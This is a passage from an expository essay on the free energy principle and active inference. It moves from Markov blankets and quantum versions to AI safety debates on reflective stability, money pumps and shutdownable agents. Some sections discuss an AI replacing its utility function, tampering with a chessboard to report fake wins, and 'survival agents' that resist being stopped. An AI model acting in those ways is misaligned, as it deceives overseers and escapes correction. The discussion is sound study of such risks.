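Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but see a continuum where Bruineberg and his co-authors see a sharp line. A researcher can start with a blanket as a convenience and add mechanisms, such as the processes by which a cell makes its membrane, until the model can be used to make definite claims about a real boundary. This is a reasonable account of good modelling, and it means the evidence for the boundary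 comes from the added biology, which the researcher has to find by studying cells.

They draw a similar contrast between being a model and having one. The Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine, is a model of its surroundings in the sense that an observer can describe its motion as inference. A brain may have a model, which it uses to imagine things that are not there. Seth and colleagues suggest that it is reasonable to say a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to predictions one would not otherwise have made. There is some support for such a hypothesis about the neurons in Isomura's experiment, but none for a governor.

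Raja and four colleagues challenged the scope of the principle in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). As Ramstead summarises their argument, the principle covers only systems with Markov blankets, so it excludes some interesting systems that have none. He agrees that the argument is valid but denies that large systems lack blankets in the leaky sense. He suggests that leaky blankets could even apply to a candle flame, which Friston had excluded in 2013 because its boundary does not last.

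Raja and his colleagues also claim that the free energy principle is nothing special, because other methods would serve as well. One example is the maximum entropy principle, under which a modeller chooses the least committal probabilities that fit what she knows. Ramstead answers that the two principles are mathematically equivalent, with the free energy principle describing a system from the standpoint of the thing inside it and the maximum entropy principle from that of an observer. If he is right, a modeller can leave out the talk of beliefs without losing any predictions.

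Jeff Beck and Ramstead turned the idea of a changing boundary into an algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). The algorithm takes recordings of many small parts, labels each part at each moment as surroundings, boundary or interior, and learns rules for how the labelled groups behave. The fitting method is itself a form of variational inference. Because the labels can change, the algorithm can follow an object that moves through a medium or exchanges matter with its surroundings. Beck and Ramstead report that the algorithm correctly labelled a Newton's cradle (a row of hanging steel balls that knock against each other), a burning fuse, the Lorenz equations and a simulated cell.

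The fuse is the most informative of the four examples. Each section of it is part of the surroundings until the flame arrives, then belongs to the burning object for a while. The algorithm picks out the moving flame, as a person would, which a fixed blanket could not do. This helps answer the objection that blankets must stay in one place. But no one would call a burning fuse an agent, so the algorithm's ability to identify objects leaves open which of them act for reasons.

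### Paths instead of states

Many of the objections so far concern the steady state. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) removes it from the argument and instead assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, or paths.

A cup of tea shows the idea. Suppose it loses 2 °C a minute on average, and draughts make the loss vary with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The surprisal of a minute's cooling is then

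(departure from the average loss)² / 2 + a constant.

A loss of 4 °C in that minute has a surprisal 2 nats higher than a loss of 2 °C, so it is about a seventh as probable. If the draughts are independent from one minute to the next, the surprisal of a longer path is the sum of the surprisals of its minutes. Physicists call this sum the action. The path of least action is the one the tea would follow with no draughts.

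Friston and colleagues allow for fluctuations that are smooth instead of independent from moment to moment. They describe a short path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at a single instant. This description is exact if the flow is linear, but otherwise it is accurate only for a short time.

Working with paths also removes the mismatch between the two definitions of a blanket. The surprisal of a path has one term for each state, and each term contains only that state and whatever directly influences it. If no term contains both internal and external states, and the random disturbances are independent, then the internal and external paths are independent given the blanket's whole path. This independence holds in the four-variable counterexample because the blanket's history includes information that its present value has lost.

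The middle of the three blocks is not a blanket for paths, because it responds to both neighbours. If it warms up while the outer block is cold, the inner block was probably hot, so the outer and inner blocks are still dependent given the middle block's path. To be a blanket for paths, the middle block would need an outer face and an inner face that serve as separate sensory and active states.

The rest of the argument follows the old one. Each blanket path has a most likely internal path and a probability distribution over external paths. If no two blanket paths share the same most likely internal path, that internal path can represent a belief about external paths. Friston and colleagues define this belief as the exact posterior, so its free energy equals the surprisal, and they call the proof "straightforward by construction". For nonlinear systems, they argue only that many maps between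 paths have the required property.

The new version requires no steady state, only that the flow stay the same over the period in question. It can therefore describe embryos and dying animals, which the old version could not. But it also applies to the inner block that generated more heat as it got hotter, so that its temperature ran away. The block's path of least action is to go on heating up, and Friston and colleagues write that such paths can be read as the "preferred trajectories" of a system. On that reading, overheating is the block's preferred trajectory. The original argument started from survival, but the path-based one holds equally well for something heading for destruction.

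### A curious coin sorter

The path-based version also contains a new derivation of expected free energy. It concerns "conservative" particles, whose own states have no random fluctuations. (A "particle" in this literature is anything with internal states and a blanket, including a person.) For such a particle, whatever it senses fixes what it does. With that assumption, the surprisal of a course of action turns into

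expected surprisal of the sensations − expected information gain,

which has the form of expected free energy. Friston and colleagues conclude that conservative particles look as if they seek preferred sensations and try to reduce their uncertainty.

A hypothetical machine that sorts coins can help test how much "look as if" covers. Four kinds of coin arrive equally often, a gauge measures each coin, and a flap sends three kinds to the left and the fourth to the right.

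| Flap | Probability | Expected surprisal of the measurement | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.75 | 1.386 | 1.099 | 0.288 |
| Right | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |

Each kind of coin has probability 0.25, so the expected surprisal is the same on both sides. Someone who knows only that the flap went left can't tell which of three kinds of coin caused it, but the measurement would identify it. Going left therefore counts as gaining information and has the lower expected free energy, and the machine does go left more often.

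The equation is correct, but the machine goes left more often because more kinds of coin make it do so, not because it is curious. The derivation resembles the one Da Costa and colleagues gave for "precise" agents and has the same limitation. It restates how probable an action is without giving a reason for taking it.

The ambiguity term drops out of the formula here too. Friston and colleagues call it redundant for describing conservative particles, but keep it in applications so that the simulated agent seeks unambiguous situations.

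### Kinds of particle

Friston and colleagues use the path-based version to sort particles into kinds.

| Kinds | What separates them |
|---|---|
| Inert or active | An active particle has active states, through which its inside can affect the world. An inert one has none. |
| Dissipative or conservative | Random fluctuations disturb the states of a dissipative particle. In a conservative one they are negligible. |
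| Ordinary or strange | The active states of an ordinary particle directly influence its inside. In a strange one they do so only by way of the senses. |

In the 2019 monograph, "inert" described things whose internal fluctuations cancel out. It now describes things whose inside cannot affect the outside, and Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. Nobody could observe whether such a thing makes inferences, and they say that their theory therefore avoids panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. They also suggest that all large objects may count as conservative.

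The argument therefore depends on the word "strange". A strange particle's actions are hidden from its internal states, which must infer them from their sensory effects, along with everything else in the world. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish that, to an onlooker, searches for food particles and eats them. In the fish's own model, the water happens to carry it along in a way that keeps bringing food to its mouth. Its muscles produce the movements it believes it will make.

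In a simulation of this kind, an agent looked at a picture that might be an upright face, an inverted one or a rotated one. It made eight eye movements, each to where it expected to learn most, and was less likely to look again at places it had just seen. This resembles human vision. The researchers wrote the three hypotheses into the agent's generative model and gave it the rule of minimising expected free energy, so the behaviour illustrates what a strange particle can do but doesn't show that all strange particles do it.

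The category seems to exclude stones, because any part of a stone that acts on its surroundings is also in contact with the interior and directly affects it. However, it seems to include thermostats, because the heater affects the controller only by warming the room, which the sensor detects. The coin sorter seems to qualify too.

Worse, the category may leave out bacteria. In their 2020 reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston and his co-authors drew a bacillus whose active states lie between the senses and the interior and influence the interior directly. This makes the bacillus ordinary, even though the thermostat counts as strange. Drawing the bacillus differently could change this, but then its classification would depend on the choice of diagram.

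Friston and colleagues accept that a thermostat shows a weak and perhaps trivial form of what they call sentience. They say they were also deliberately vague about how far ahead a particle plans, which may range from reflexes to long-term curiosity. A system's reasons to preserve itself depend heavily on how far ahead it plans, and being a strange particle does not determine how far that is.

### What sort of claim it is

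The replies to these objections depend on different views of what the principle is. An entry on the forum LessWrong describes it as an unfalsifiable theorem. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel add that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way. In the path-based paper, Friston and colleagues call it "a method for describing the behaviour of certain kinds of particles".

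As a method of description, the free energy principle can be more or less useful, but it can't be false. Friston and colleagues compare it with the complete class theorem, a result in statistics which they say guarantees that for any behaviour and any preferences, there are prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal. A modeller can therefore always find beliefs that fit, so the fair test is whether a model with beliefs predicts new behaviour better than a simpler model without them.

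Friston and colleagues also argue that internal states are unobservable by construction, because an observer has access only to the blanket and so can say only that it "looks as if" those states encode beliefs. But they acknowledge that neuroscientists routinely measure internal states with electrodes and scanners, as Isomura and colleagues did with their cultured neurons. The claim that particular cells encode a particular belief then becomes a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

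The assumptions can also be tested. Friston and colleagues propose fitting rival models to recordings of a particle and its surroundings to see whether the fluctuations are smooth and whether the influences follow the pattern the blanket requires. They cite a worked example using brain images and say it remains to be seen how far such procedures will go.

The principle can also be read as a law of nature that living things keep to a characteristic range of states and die if they stray from it. This is the reading that makes the theory attractive as an account of agency, but it is an empirical claim and doesn't inherit the certainty of the mathematics. Someone who argues that an organism *must* seek its own survival because the free energy lemma is a theorem is treating this empirical claim as if it had been proved mathematically.

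### Organisms that rebuild themselves

In her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), the philosopher Kathryn Nave disputes the supposed law, arguing that survival is not a matter of returning to a fixed set of states. She expanded the criticism into a book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025).

Her main example is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, in a basement outside Reading. It monitors millions of sensors and keeps the transmission lines at 400 kilovolts. When demand rises, it can order a power station in Wales to release stored water. The centre also depends on its own success, because its backup generators would run out if the grid failed for long. By the standard of stability under disturbance, it regulates itself better than many animals do.

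Yet Nave thinks that the centre has no stake in the outcome. If the power goes off, its copper wires and silicon chips stay as they are, and when the power returns the centre carries on as before. A living cell's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, keep breaking down, and the cell's own activity replaces them. That activity also depends on those parts, so a cell that stops working soon ceases to exist. If minimising surprisal is all there is to having goals, she argues, then a pendulum that returns to rest has them too. A free energy theorist must either treat talk of goals as a convenience or accept a kind of animism.

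Nave also claims that organisms have no fixed parts or rules, because they replace their matter and, over time, acquire ways of behaving that nobody could have listed in advance. If so, nobody can write down one set of equations whose steady state defines the organism.

Nave proposes replacing stability with "closure of constraints", an idea from the theorists Montévil, Moreno and Mossio. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy, as a blood vessel channels blood. Constraints form a closed network if each depends on the others for its upkeep. For example, the heart drives blood through the vessels, and the blood keeps both the heart and the vessels alive. Nave holds that only a system of this kind, which must keep finding energy to rebuild itself, has its own existence as a goal.

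The revisions answer part of this. Beck and Ramstead's labels can follow an object while its matter changes, so replacing its parts is no longer a difficulty in itself. In his reply to Raja and colleagues, Ramstead says that most biological processes still serve to maintain set points, such as body temperature. When the set points drift, he thinks the model needs extra structure to govern the drift. A fever fits this well, since the body maintains a higher temperature for some days and then returns to the old one.

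The changing rules are harder to accommodate. The path-based version doesn't require a steady state, but it still assumes that the flow stays the same over the period it describes. A theorist could describe a caterpillar over one afternoon and the butterfly over another some weeks later, using different variables and equations, but neither description would include the process that turned one into the other. Nave wants that part of persistence explained. Friston and colleagues list as a related open question whether the way living things produce themselves amounts to building blankets on a slow timescale.

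Frozen embryos pose a difficulty for Nave's own account. Clinics keep them for years with virtually no metabolism, and some later grow into children. While frozen, an embryo is much like the control centre with the power off. Nave could say that the cold also halts the decay that metabolism normally repairs, so the embryo is precarious again as soon as it thaws. That seems right, but the copper in the control centre corrodes too, so the difference between it and the cell would depend on how fast their parts decay.

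## From 2021: the quantum version and the claimed limit of agency

A frozen embryo and a control centre without power ordinarily count as separate things because each fills its own region of space. Quantum physics has a stricter test of whether there are two things or one. *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (Fields, Friston and colleagues, 2022) reformulates the free energy principle using that test and concludes that, given unlimited time, the principle drives a thing to merge with its surroundings. In the same year, a contributor to an online AI alignment forum presented this conclusion as the physical limit of agency.

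### Questions across a boundary

Friston's 2019 monograph assumed a space in which things are located and random fluctuations that are the same for every observer. The quantum version needs neither assumption. It starts from an isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with anything else, and divides it into two parts, which could be two atoms or a person and the rest of the universe.

Fields and colleagues treat every interaction between the parts as an exchange of bits, which are answers to yes-or-no questions. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues, 2023) describes this exchange as a cycle. One part writes a string of bits on the boundary, and the other reads it and then writes a string of the same length for the first to read. One part's actions are therefore the other's sensations. The boundary serves as a Markov blanket, but it consists only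 of the bits the parts can exchange and need not be a surface in space.

Recording a bit irreversibly takes a minimum amount of energy, and that implies a minimum time. Fields and colleagues estimate that at body temperature this time is roughly 30 femtoseconds (30 millionths of a billionth of a second), about as long as a molecular bond takes to vibrate.

To read a bit, a system also needs a physical standard of comparison, called a quantum reference frame. Suppose one part stores a bit by setting a particle's spin to "up". If the other part measures the spin along the same axis, it gets "up" every time. If it measures at right angles to that axis, it gets "up" half the time, at random. Neither part can observe which axis the other is using, so a mismatch looks just like ordinary noise.

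In this theory, an agent is a system that observes some of the bits on its boundary, uses others as a memory, and leaves the rest unobserved as a source of energy and a place to dump heat. The definition doesn't mention goals or plans. Fields and colleagues accept that even black holes and quantum fields can count as agents, if one assumes that these systems choose their reference frames freely.

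### Two qubits

All of this applies only if the two parts are separable. The simplest example is a pair of qubits, quantum systems that each have two distinguishable states, 0 and 1. An isolated pair is separable if each qubit has a definite state of its own, for example if both are 0. The pair is entangled if it has a definite state but neither qubit does. The best-known case is a Bell state, an equal quantum combination of "both 0" and "both 1".

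Entanglement entropy measures how far a pair is from being separable:

S = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the p are the weights of the matched alternatives that make up the joint state. "Both 0" is a single alternative with weight 1, so S is zero. The Bell state has two alternatives with weight 0.5 each, so S is 1 bit, the most that two qubits can have.

Measuring one qubit of a Bell pair gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and measuring whether the other is 0 or 1 then gives the same result. Two coins sealed in envelopes with the same side up would also match, but anyone who knew everything about the pair would know which side of each coin was up. The joint state of a Bell pair can be known exactly while the result for each qubit on its own remains completely random.

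In the quantum version, self-evidencing means that a system stays separable from its surroundings. This separability is always approximate. It requires the interaction between the system and its surroundings to be weak compared with the dynamics within each, and it lasts only until the two become strongly entangled.

### Why perfect prediction would merge two things

Fields and colleagues divide an agent's prediction error into insufficient learning and noise. A woman trying to predict when her neighbour will switch on his porch light may fail through insufficient learning, because she hasn't yet noticed that he does it at dusk. She may also fail because he sometimes does it when his phone rings, which she can't hear. Those times are noise to her, even though they aren't random.

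Fields and colleagues then ask what would happen if the error fell to zero for everything an agent observes. They assume the agent can learn perfectly given unlimited time, which leaves only the noise. To remove the noise, the agent and its surroundings would have to use the same reference frames on the same bits. But no finite string of bits can fully describe a quantum reference frame, so only the frame itself could perfectly predict what it will do next. The agent would need an exact replica of the frame, and by the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. They conclude that with zero error, the agent and its surroundings must be entangled rather than separable.

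They find the same tendency in unitarity, the basic axiom of quantum theory, which implies that an isolated system never loses information. They say unitary evolution also drives isolated systems towards entanglement, so they call the free energy principle "asymptotically equivalent" to unitarity.

The argument from prediction error shows at most that an agent can't both predict perfectly and remain separable. One could equally conclude that a separable agent's error never reaches zero. Fields and colleagues concede that in practice minimising free energy leads only to the "best feasible predictability", and an agent that stops there has no need to merge with anything.

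Even perfect prediction doesn't always require entanglement. The no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown state, but it allows two systems to be in the same known state. If two systems only ever write 0 to each other, each predicts the other perfectly and they remain separable. A system with more complicated behaviour might be impossible to predict perfectly without entanglement.

Entanglement also does not make an agent's own observations predictable. Measuring either qubit of a Bell pair gives a result with a surprisal of 0.693 nats, the highest average possible for a measurement with two outcomes. The first person to measure learns what her colleague will find, but she could not have predicted her own result. Since free energy is never below surprisal, it would be odd for a process that minimises free energy to produce a Bell pair as its end state.

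The claim of equivalence is also too strong. Even if the free energy principle and unitarity both led to entanglement, they could still imply entirely different paths to it.

### The forum exchange

The 2022 exchange began when someone asked why AI safety researchers still treat expected utility maximisers as the typical dangerous AI. The questioner pointed out that humans pursue goals without maximising expected utility, and that nobody seemed to know a training method that reliably produces maximisers. A system made of several subagents with different preferences might also avoid being exploited without a single utility function.

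One reply defended the maximiser as a theoretical tool. A highly capable system with full access to its own code may be easier to describe than the first system that is barely general. If so, researchers can study the extreme case and work back from it.

Another contributor objected that physics already supplies the extreme case, and that it isn't an expected utility maximiser. On this view, a self-modifying agent goes through four stages. It first becomes generally intelligent, then pursues instrumental goals as fully as possible, then predicts its environment as well as possible, and finally becomes maximally entangled with it. Since a maximally entangled system would be indistinguishable from its environment, the contributor called the limit "uninteresting" and concluded that reasoning from limits is of little use here. (The same contributor argued that active inference agents are reflectively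 stable.)

The maximiser's defender replied that they had never meant it as a limit of agency, only as the least obviously unstable kind of agent anyone had described. The objection was therefore partly misdirected, but the claim about the limit is worth examining on its own.

Part of the free energy principle's appeal is that it doesn't depend on how an agent is built. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* gives this as a reason to value it, since nobody knows what design the first artificial general intelligence will have or how later designs will develop. But a limit that applies to every isolated quantum system also applies to a stone and to an expected utility maximiser, so it can't favour one way of making decisions over another.

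### A limit in time

The limit in the paper describes what happens as the number of observations grows without end, whereas the four stages are supposed to describe increasing ability. In Fields and colleagues' own example, an atom absorbs a photon, which stops being a separate thing as its state becomes entangled with the atom's. The photon therefore reaches the supposed last stage of agency almost at once, without going through the others.

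The classical version of the theory has a different limit. Fields and colleagues explain that a perfect classical predictor would be completely synchronized with its environment but still separate from it in space. Huygens's pendulum clocks come close to this synchrony without being intelligent. An agent's ability depends on what it can predict and control in complicated surroundings, and neither the classical nor the quantum limit measures that.

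A finite isolated system may not even approach a limit as time passes. Fields and colleagues assume that every system has a finite number of distinguishable states. Suppose two qubits both start in state 0 and their interaction gradually flips them together, with entanglement first reaching its maximum after one millisecond.

| Time (ms) | Probability that both are 0 | Probability that both are 1 | Entanglement entropy (bits) |
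|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 0.601 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.146 | 0.854 | 0.601 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The qubits become unentangled again after two milliseconds and return to their starting state after four. This cycle repeats forever, with an average entanglement of 0.557 bits. If the interaction instead depended only on whether the qubits had the same value, without flipping either of them, qubits that both started at 0 would never become entangled.

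A larger system behaves like a clock with many hands that turn at different speeds. If the number of hands is finite, they will all eventually return very close to where they started. For anything the size of a cell, this would take an extremely long time, and the system could spend nearly all of that time close to maximal entanglement. Whether it does depends on the starting state and the interaction, so it doesn't follow from unitarity alone.

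### Warm bodies

Real agents are warm and constantly exchange heat, light and matter with their surroundings. These exchanges change which things become entangled with which, although a person and the rest of the universe together still form an isolated system.

Suppose one qubit of a Bell pair interacts with a third qubit, such as a passing particle of air, so that measuring all three would now give either all 0s or all 1s. The three are then entangled as a group. The original two still match when measured this way, but as a pair they are no longer entangled. A warm body has interactions like this all the time, so it doesn't stay entangled with any particular thing it might want to predict, such as another person or a market. Its entanglement spreads through the air and light around it.

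Physicists call this process decoherence, and in the standard account it takes a tiny fraction of a second for an object of everyday size. On that account, every animal is already entangled with its environment. Animals still act as agents, for example by looking for food, so some entanglement is not enough to end an agent.

*Maximal* entanglement, by contrast, would make the state of the smaller part completely random, as it does for one qubit of a Bell pair. Taken literally, this would make every possible arrangement of an animal's matter equally probable, and almost none of those arrangements is an animal. The entropy of its states would be as high as possible, whereas the survival argument of 2006 began from the observation that a living thing keeps that entropy low.

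Fields and colleagues don't estimate how long an organism would take to reach the limit. Their figure of 30 femtoseconds is the minimum time to record one bit and doesn't measure how long an organism can keep its boundary. They suggest that well-designed experiments may find entanglement in organisms under ordinary conditions. This would be remarkable, but it wouldn't show that the organisms were approaching the limit.

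By the paper's own definitions, a system that reached the limit would no longer be an agent. An agent has to sort the bits on its boundary, and without separability there is no boundary. The system would also have failed at self-evidencing, which means staying separable. Fields and colleagues also describe separability as a resource for ordinary communication and computation, so a capable agent would have reason to protect it rather than drift into entanglement.

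The forum contributor was right to find this limit uninteresting, but the conclusion about reasoning from limits doesn't follow. Every car eventually rusts, but that doesn't determine how fast cars can go. Safety researchers want to know what a highly capable agent that could rewrite itself would be like while it still exists. Da Costa and colleagues' case for active inference doesn't depend on the limit either.

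### Expected utility and the money pump

The main argument for expecting capable agents to maximise expected utility is about competence. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and rejects it. The argument applies to AI the reasoning that Schwarz examines, and it rests on four axioms about preferences between options, including gambles.

| Axiom | What it requires |
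|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. |
| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is probable enough, and keep B when C is probable enough. |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of getting C instead is added to both. |

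An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The next step in the argument is meant to show that an agent that violates any of them can be exploited. Suppose an agent violates transitivity by preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, a trader can sell it cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, leaving it with its original drink and three pennies poorer. This series of trades is called a money pump. On this argument, developers will work hard to make advanced AI systems competent, so the systems will not be exploitable and must therefore satisfy the axioms.

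Bales objects that nobody has found a money-pump argument for continuity. Suppose a robot considers a human death so bad that it won't accept any risk of one, however small, to save a penny. It would pay a penny to remove a risk of one in ten or one in a billion. This isn't a guaranteed loss, because the robot gets a reduction in risk for its money, though it may look extravagant. One could reply that advanced AI will avoid this sort of behaviour too, but Bales doubts that it necessarily will, and some designers might want it.

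The argument for completeness is disputed. Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a sculpture, even if either loses a penny in value. It might swap the painting for the sculpture, and then the sculpture for the painting minus a penny. But it can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up. Bales suspects that the argument works if the aim is only to model how an AI will behave, though he cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argues that it fails for AI.

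In *All of EJT's Comments + Replies*, EJT explains that if capable agents can have incomplete preferences, designers could try to use such preferences to build an AI that people can shut down. An AI with no preference between shutting down now and later, even when the later option is made slightly better or worse, might have no reason to give anything up to prevent either. If the argument for completeness succeeded, this design would eventually become impossible as AIs became more competent.

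Bales also mentions a suggestion by Garrabrant that the whole argument fails under a rival decision theory. The money pump for independence, for example, typically relies on an agent that accepts a trade before a coin toss and reverses it after seeing the result. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance and sticks to it, like the one that pays the predictor $10, would refuse the second trade, so it could violate independence without losing money.

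The exploitability argument is at least about the right kind of limit, namely which patterns of choice would survive pressure to become more competent. It doesn't establish that only expected utility maximisation would survive. Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI instead of one, and thinks that how such a system makes decisions may sometimes matter less than what goals, if any, it is likely to develop.

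## From 2022: the claim that active inference is reflectively stable

People who depend on an AI system will want to know whether it is reflectively stable, meaning that it would keep its goals once it could rewrite itself. The forum contributor who in 2022 described entanglement as the limit of agency also claimed that any physical theory of agency has to guarantee reflective stability, and that active inference does so by construction.

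The argument runs as follows:

1. An active inference agent acts to go on being itself for as long as possible.
2. It pursues instrumental means, such as accurate prediction, because they serve that end.
3. However it redefines itself, from that moment on it wants to be the redefined self.
4. The only way out is to stop wanting to exist, as some people do. An agent that still wants to exist is therefore reflectively stable.

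The first premise treats self-evidencing as something the agent is motivated to do, but in *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston describes the "as if" only as a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. For the sake of argument, we can still assume that the agent wants to go on being itself.

The defender of expected utility maximisers had claimed only that they were the least obviously unstable agents known. The defender was not persuaded, and asked whether the contributor meant that all agents would eventually turn themselves into free energy minimisers, and whether a free energy minimiser was a rock.

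Reflective stability concerns what an agent would choose if it could change itself. A rock that lasts a long time isn't an example, because it has no goals and can't change anything. The free energy principle is supposed to describe an agent equally well before and after any change it survives, so an agent can't turn itself into something that obeys the principle, because it already does. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect an agent to keep its goals, just as the laws of mechanics, which a car obeys with or without brakes, give no reason to expect the brakes to stay in.

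The premise about redefinition has a similar gap. The father who was offered a pill that would make him indifferent to his daughter would be content with his new self after taking it. So the premise is true of him, but it doesn't explain why he refuses the pill.

An agent can fail to be reflectively stable without wanting to stop existing. A smoker with no wish to die may still wish she didn't want cigarettes, and would gladly take a pill that removed the craving.

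Demski and colleagues treat an agent as a series of "agent-moments", each of which makes one decision. In their terms, an earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later moment. Stability depends on how each moment regards the ones that follow, but the 2022 argument describes only how each moment regards itself.

### Present values and future values

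Omohundro's 2008 list of basic drives also included protecting one's goals. Everitt and colleagues formalised his argument and showed that whether a system protects its goals depends heavily on the values it uses to judge its future.

Their example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on whether its move is legal and whether it has just won. The interface has a bug that lets the program replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

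A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the values it will have at that time, so it replaces its utility function. If each step counts for 90% as much as the step before, its total score is then 10, the highest possible, however badly it plays. An "ignorant" agent judges by its present values but doesn't foresee that the replacement would change how it plays. It is indifferent to the replacement and might damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent judges by its present values and foresees the change in its play. It keeps its utility function because it would win fewer games with the new one.

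Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that can change itself in any way at any time will make only changes that leave its conduct just as good by its original values. The theorem does not cover interference with the agent's inputs, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the chessboard software to make it report wins that never happened.

The distinction also applies to active inference. If the charger is broken, the robot whose preferences are 0.95 for running and 0.05 for being off has only a 60% chance of still running at the end of the day. Its risk is then 0.556, the same as when it skipped charging.

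The robot can't mend the charger, but suppose it can edit its preferences. If it changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, they match its forecast. The risk is then zero under the new preferences but still 0.556 under the old ones, because the robot is just as likely to stop running as before.

Now suppose someone will mend the charger overnight. With its old preferences, the robot will charge tomorrow and have a 98% chance of staying on. With the edited preferences, it will skip charging, because skipping has the lower score (0, compared with 0.421 for charging). Whether it edits its preferences tonight depends on how it judges tomorrow.

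| How the robot judges tomorrow | Score if it keeps its preferences | Score if it edits them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the preferences it will have then | 0.012 | 0 | edits them |
| By its present preferences, assuming it will charge anyway | 0.012 | 0.012 | either |
| By its present preferences, foreseeing that it would stop charging | 0.012 | 0.556 | keeps them |

In every row, the edited robot would be perfectly satisfied with its new preferences, as the 2022 argument requires, but only the robot in the last row is stable.

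The chess program can give every position the highest utility. An active inference agent can't do exactly that, because its preferences are probabilities and must add up to 1. But it can get a perfect score on risk by preferring exactly what it expects.

Everitt and colleagues warn that a hedonistic agent could, in the worst case, come to care only about surviving to enjoy its altered goals. They call this a "survival agent" and give computer viruses as a very simple example of how hard such an agent can be to stop. Other hedonistic agents might not mind being switched off, and they leave open when each outcome would occur. The agent in the 2022 argument is uncomfortably similar to a survival agent, since it will accept any new definition of itself as long as it continues to exist.

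The formula for expected free energy does not supply the conditions under which the father refuses the pill. To meet them, an active inference agent would have to score any change by its present preferences, and those preferences must not favour the change. Its model of the world would have to include those preferences and its own decision procedure, and extend far enough into the future to show what the change would do. The agent would also need a decision procedure it would not want to replace.

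### Trusting a successor

An agent that judges by its present values still has to decide whether to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. Researchers call this tiling because the agent's properties would repeat through time like a tile pattern across a floor. The problem is how the original agent can know that its goals will survive.

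Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the question in 2013 for agents that rely on logical proof. Suppose a program may act only after proving that the action is safe, and has the goal of building a successor with the same rule and axioms. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will face unforeseen situations. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

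Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules out this guarantee. Any set of axioms that can prove "if these axioms prove S, then S is true" can also prove S. A program that could prove the guarantee for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. A program could prove the guarantee for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could do the same only for one with weaker axioms still, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

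Researchers have found ways round it in special cases. Fallenstein and Soares proved that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves, provided the agents can prove some helpful facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) built on this by showing that causal graphs with a particular structure allow agents to prove those facts.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, which active inference agents use. But this doesn't prove that such agents would trust their successors.

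The proofs that Demski and colleagues sketch give an idea of what a positive result would need. Besides a decision theory in which an agent chooses a whole policy at once, they study one in which it chooses each action separately, based on what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. An agent using the second theory can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and anything else pays nothing. If the agent thinks it probably presses red in the other round, it presses red in this one too. It would then have reason to turn itself into an agent that chooses both actions together.

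Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind won't prefer to modify itself if several assumptions hold, one of which rules out such failures of coordination. The agent must know what rule it will follow later, although it needn't know what the rule will recommend. Each modification may change only one of its responses. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that this is a strong assumption.

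They add that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences. This is a reason to doubt that an active inference agent would find stable goals by learning.

### Before and after the coin lands

Scott Garrabrant proposed another test in the same 2022 exchange. He argued that reflectively stable agents are "updateless", which means that after they learn something, they still care about the other ways things could have turned out. An active inference agent is not updateless, because it perceives by updating its beliefs on what it observes and then scores its plans using the updated beliefs.

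The game with the perfect predictor shows why this matters. Suppose that the predictor now asks for $100 on tails, and on heads gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100.

Suppose an active inference agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.7 to gaining $10,000, 0.2 to breaking even, and 0.1 to losing $100. The agent learns how the coin landed whichever policy it follows, so every policy has the same information gain, and the policies differ only in their expected surprisal under its preferences.

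| When it scores the policies | Paying | Refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1.330 | 1.609 | paying |
| After tails | 2.303 | 1.609 | refusing |

So if this agent foresaw the game, it too would want to rewrite itself into one that pays, even if it judged by its present preferences.

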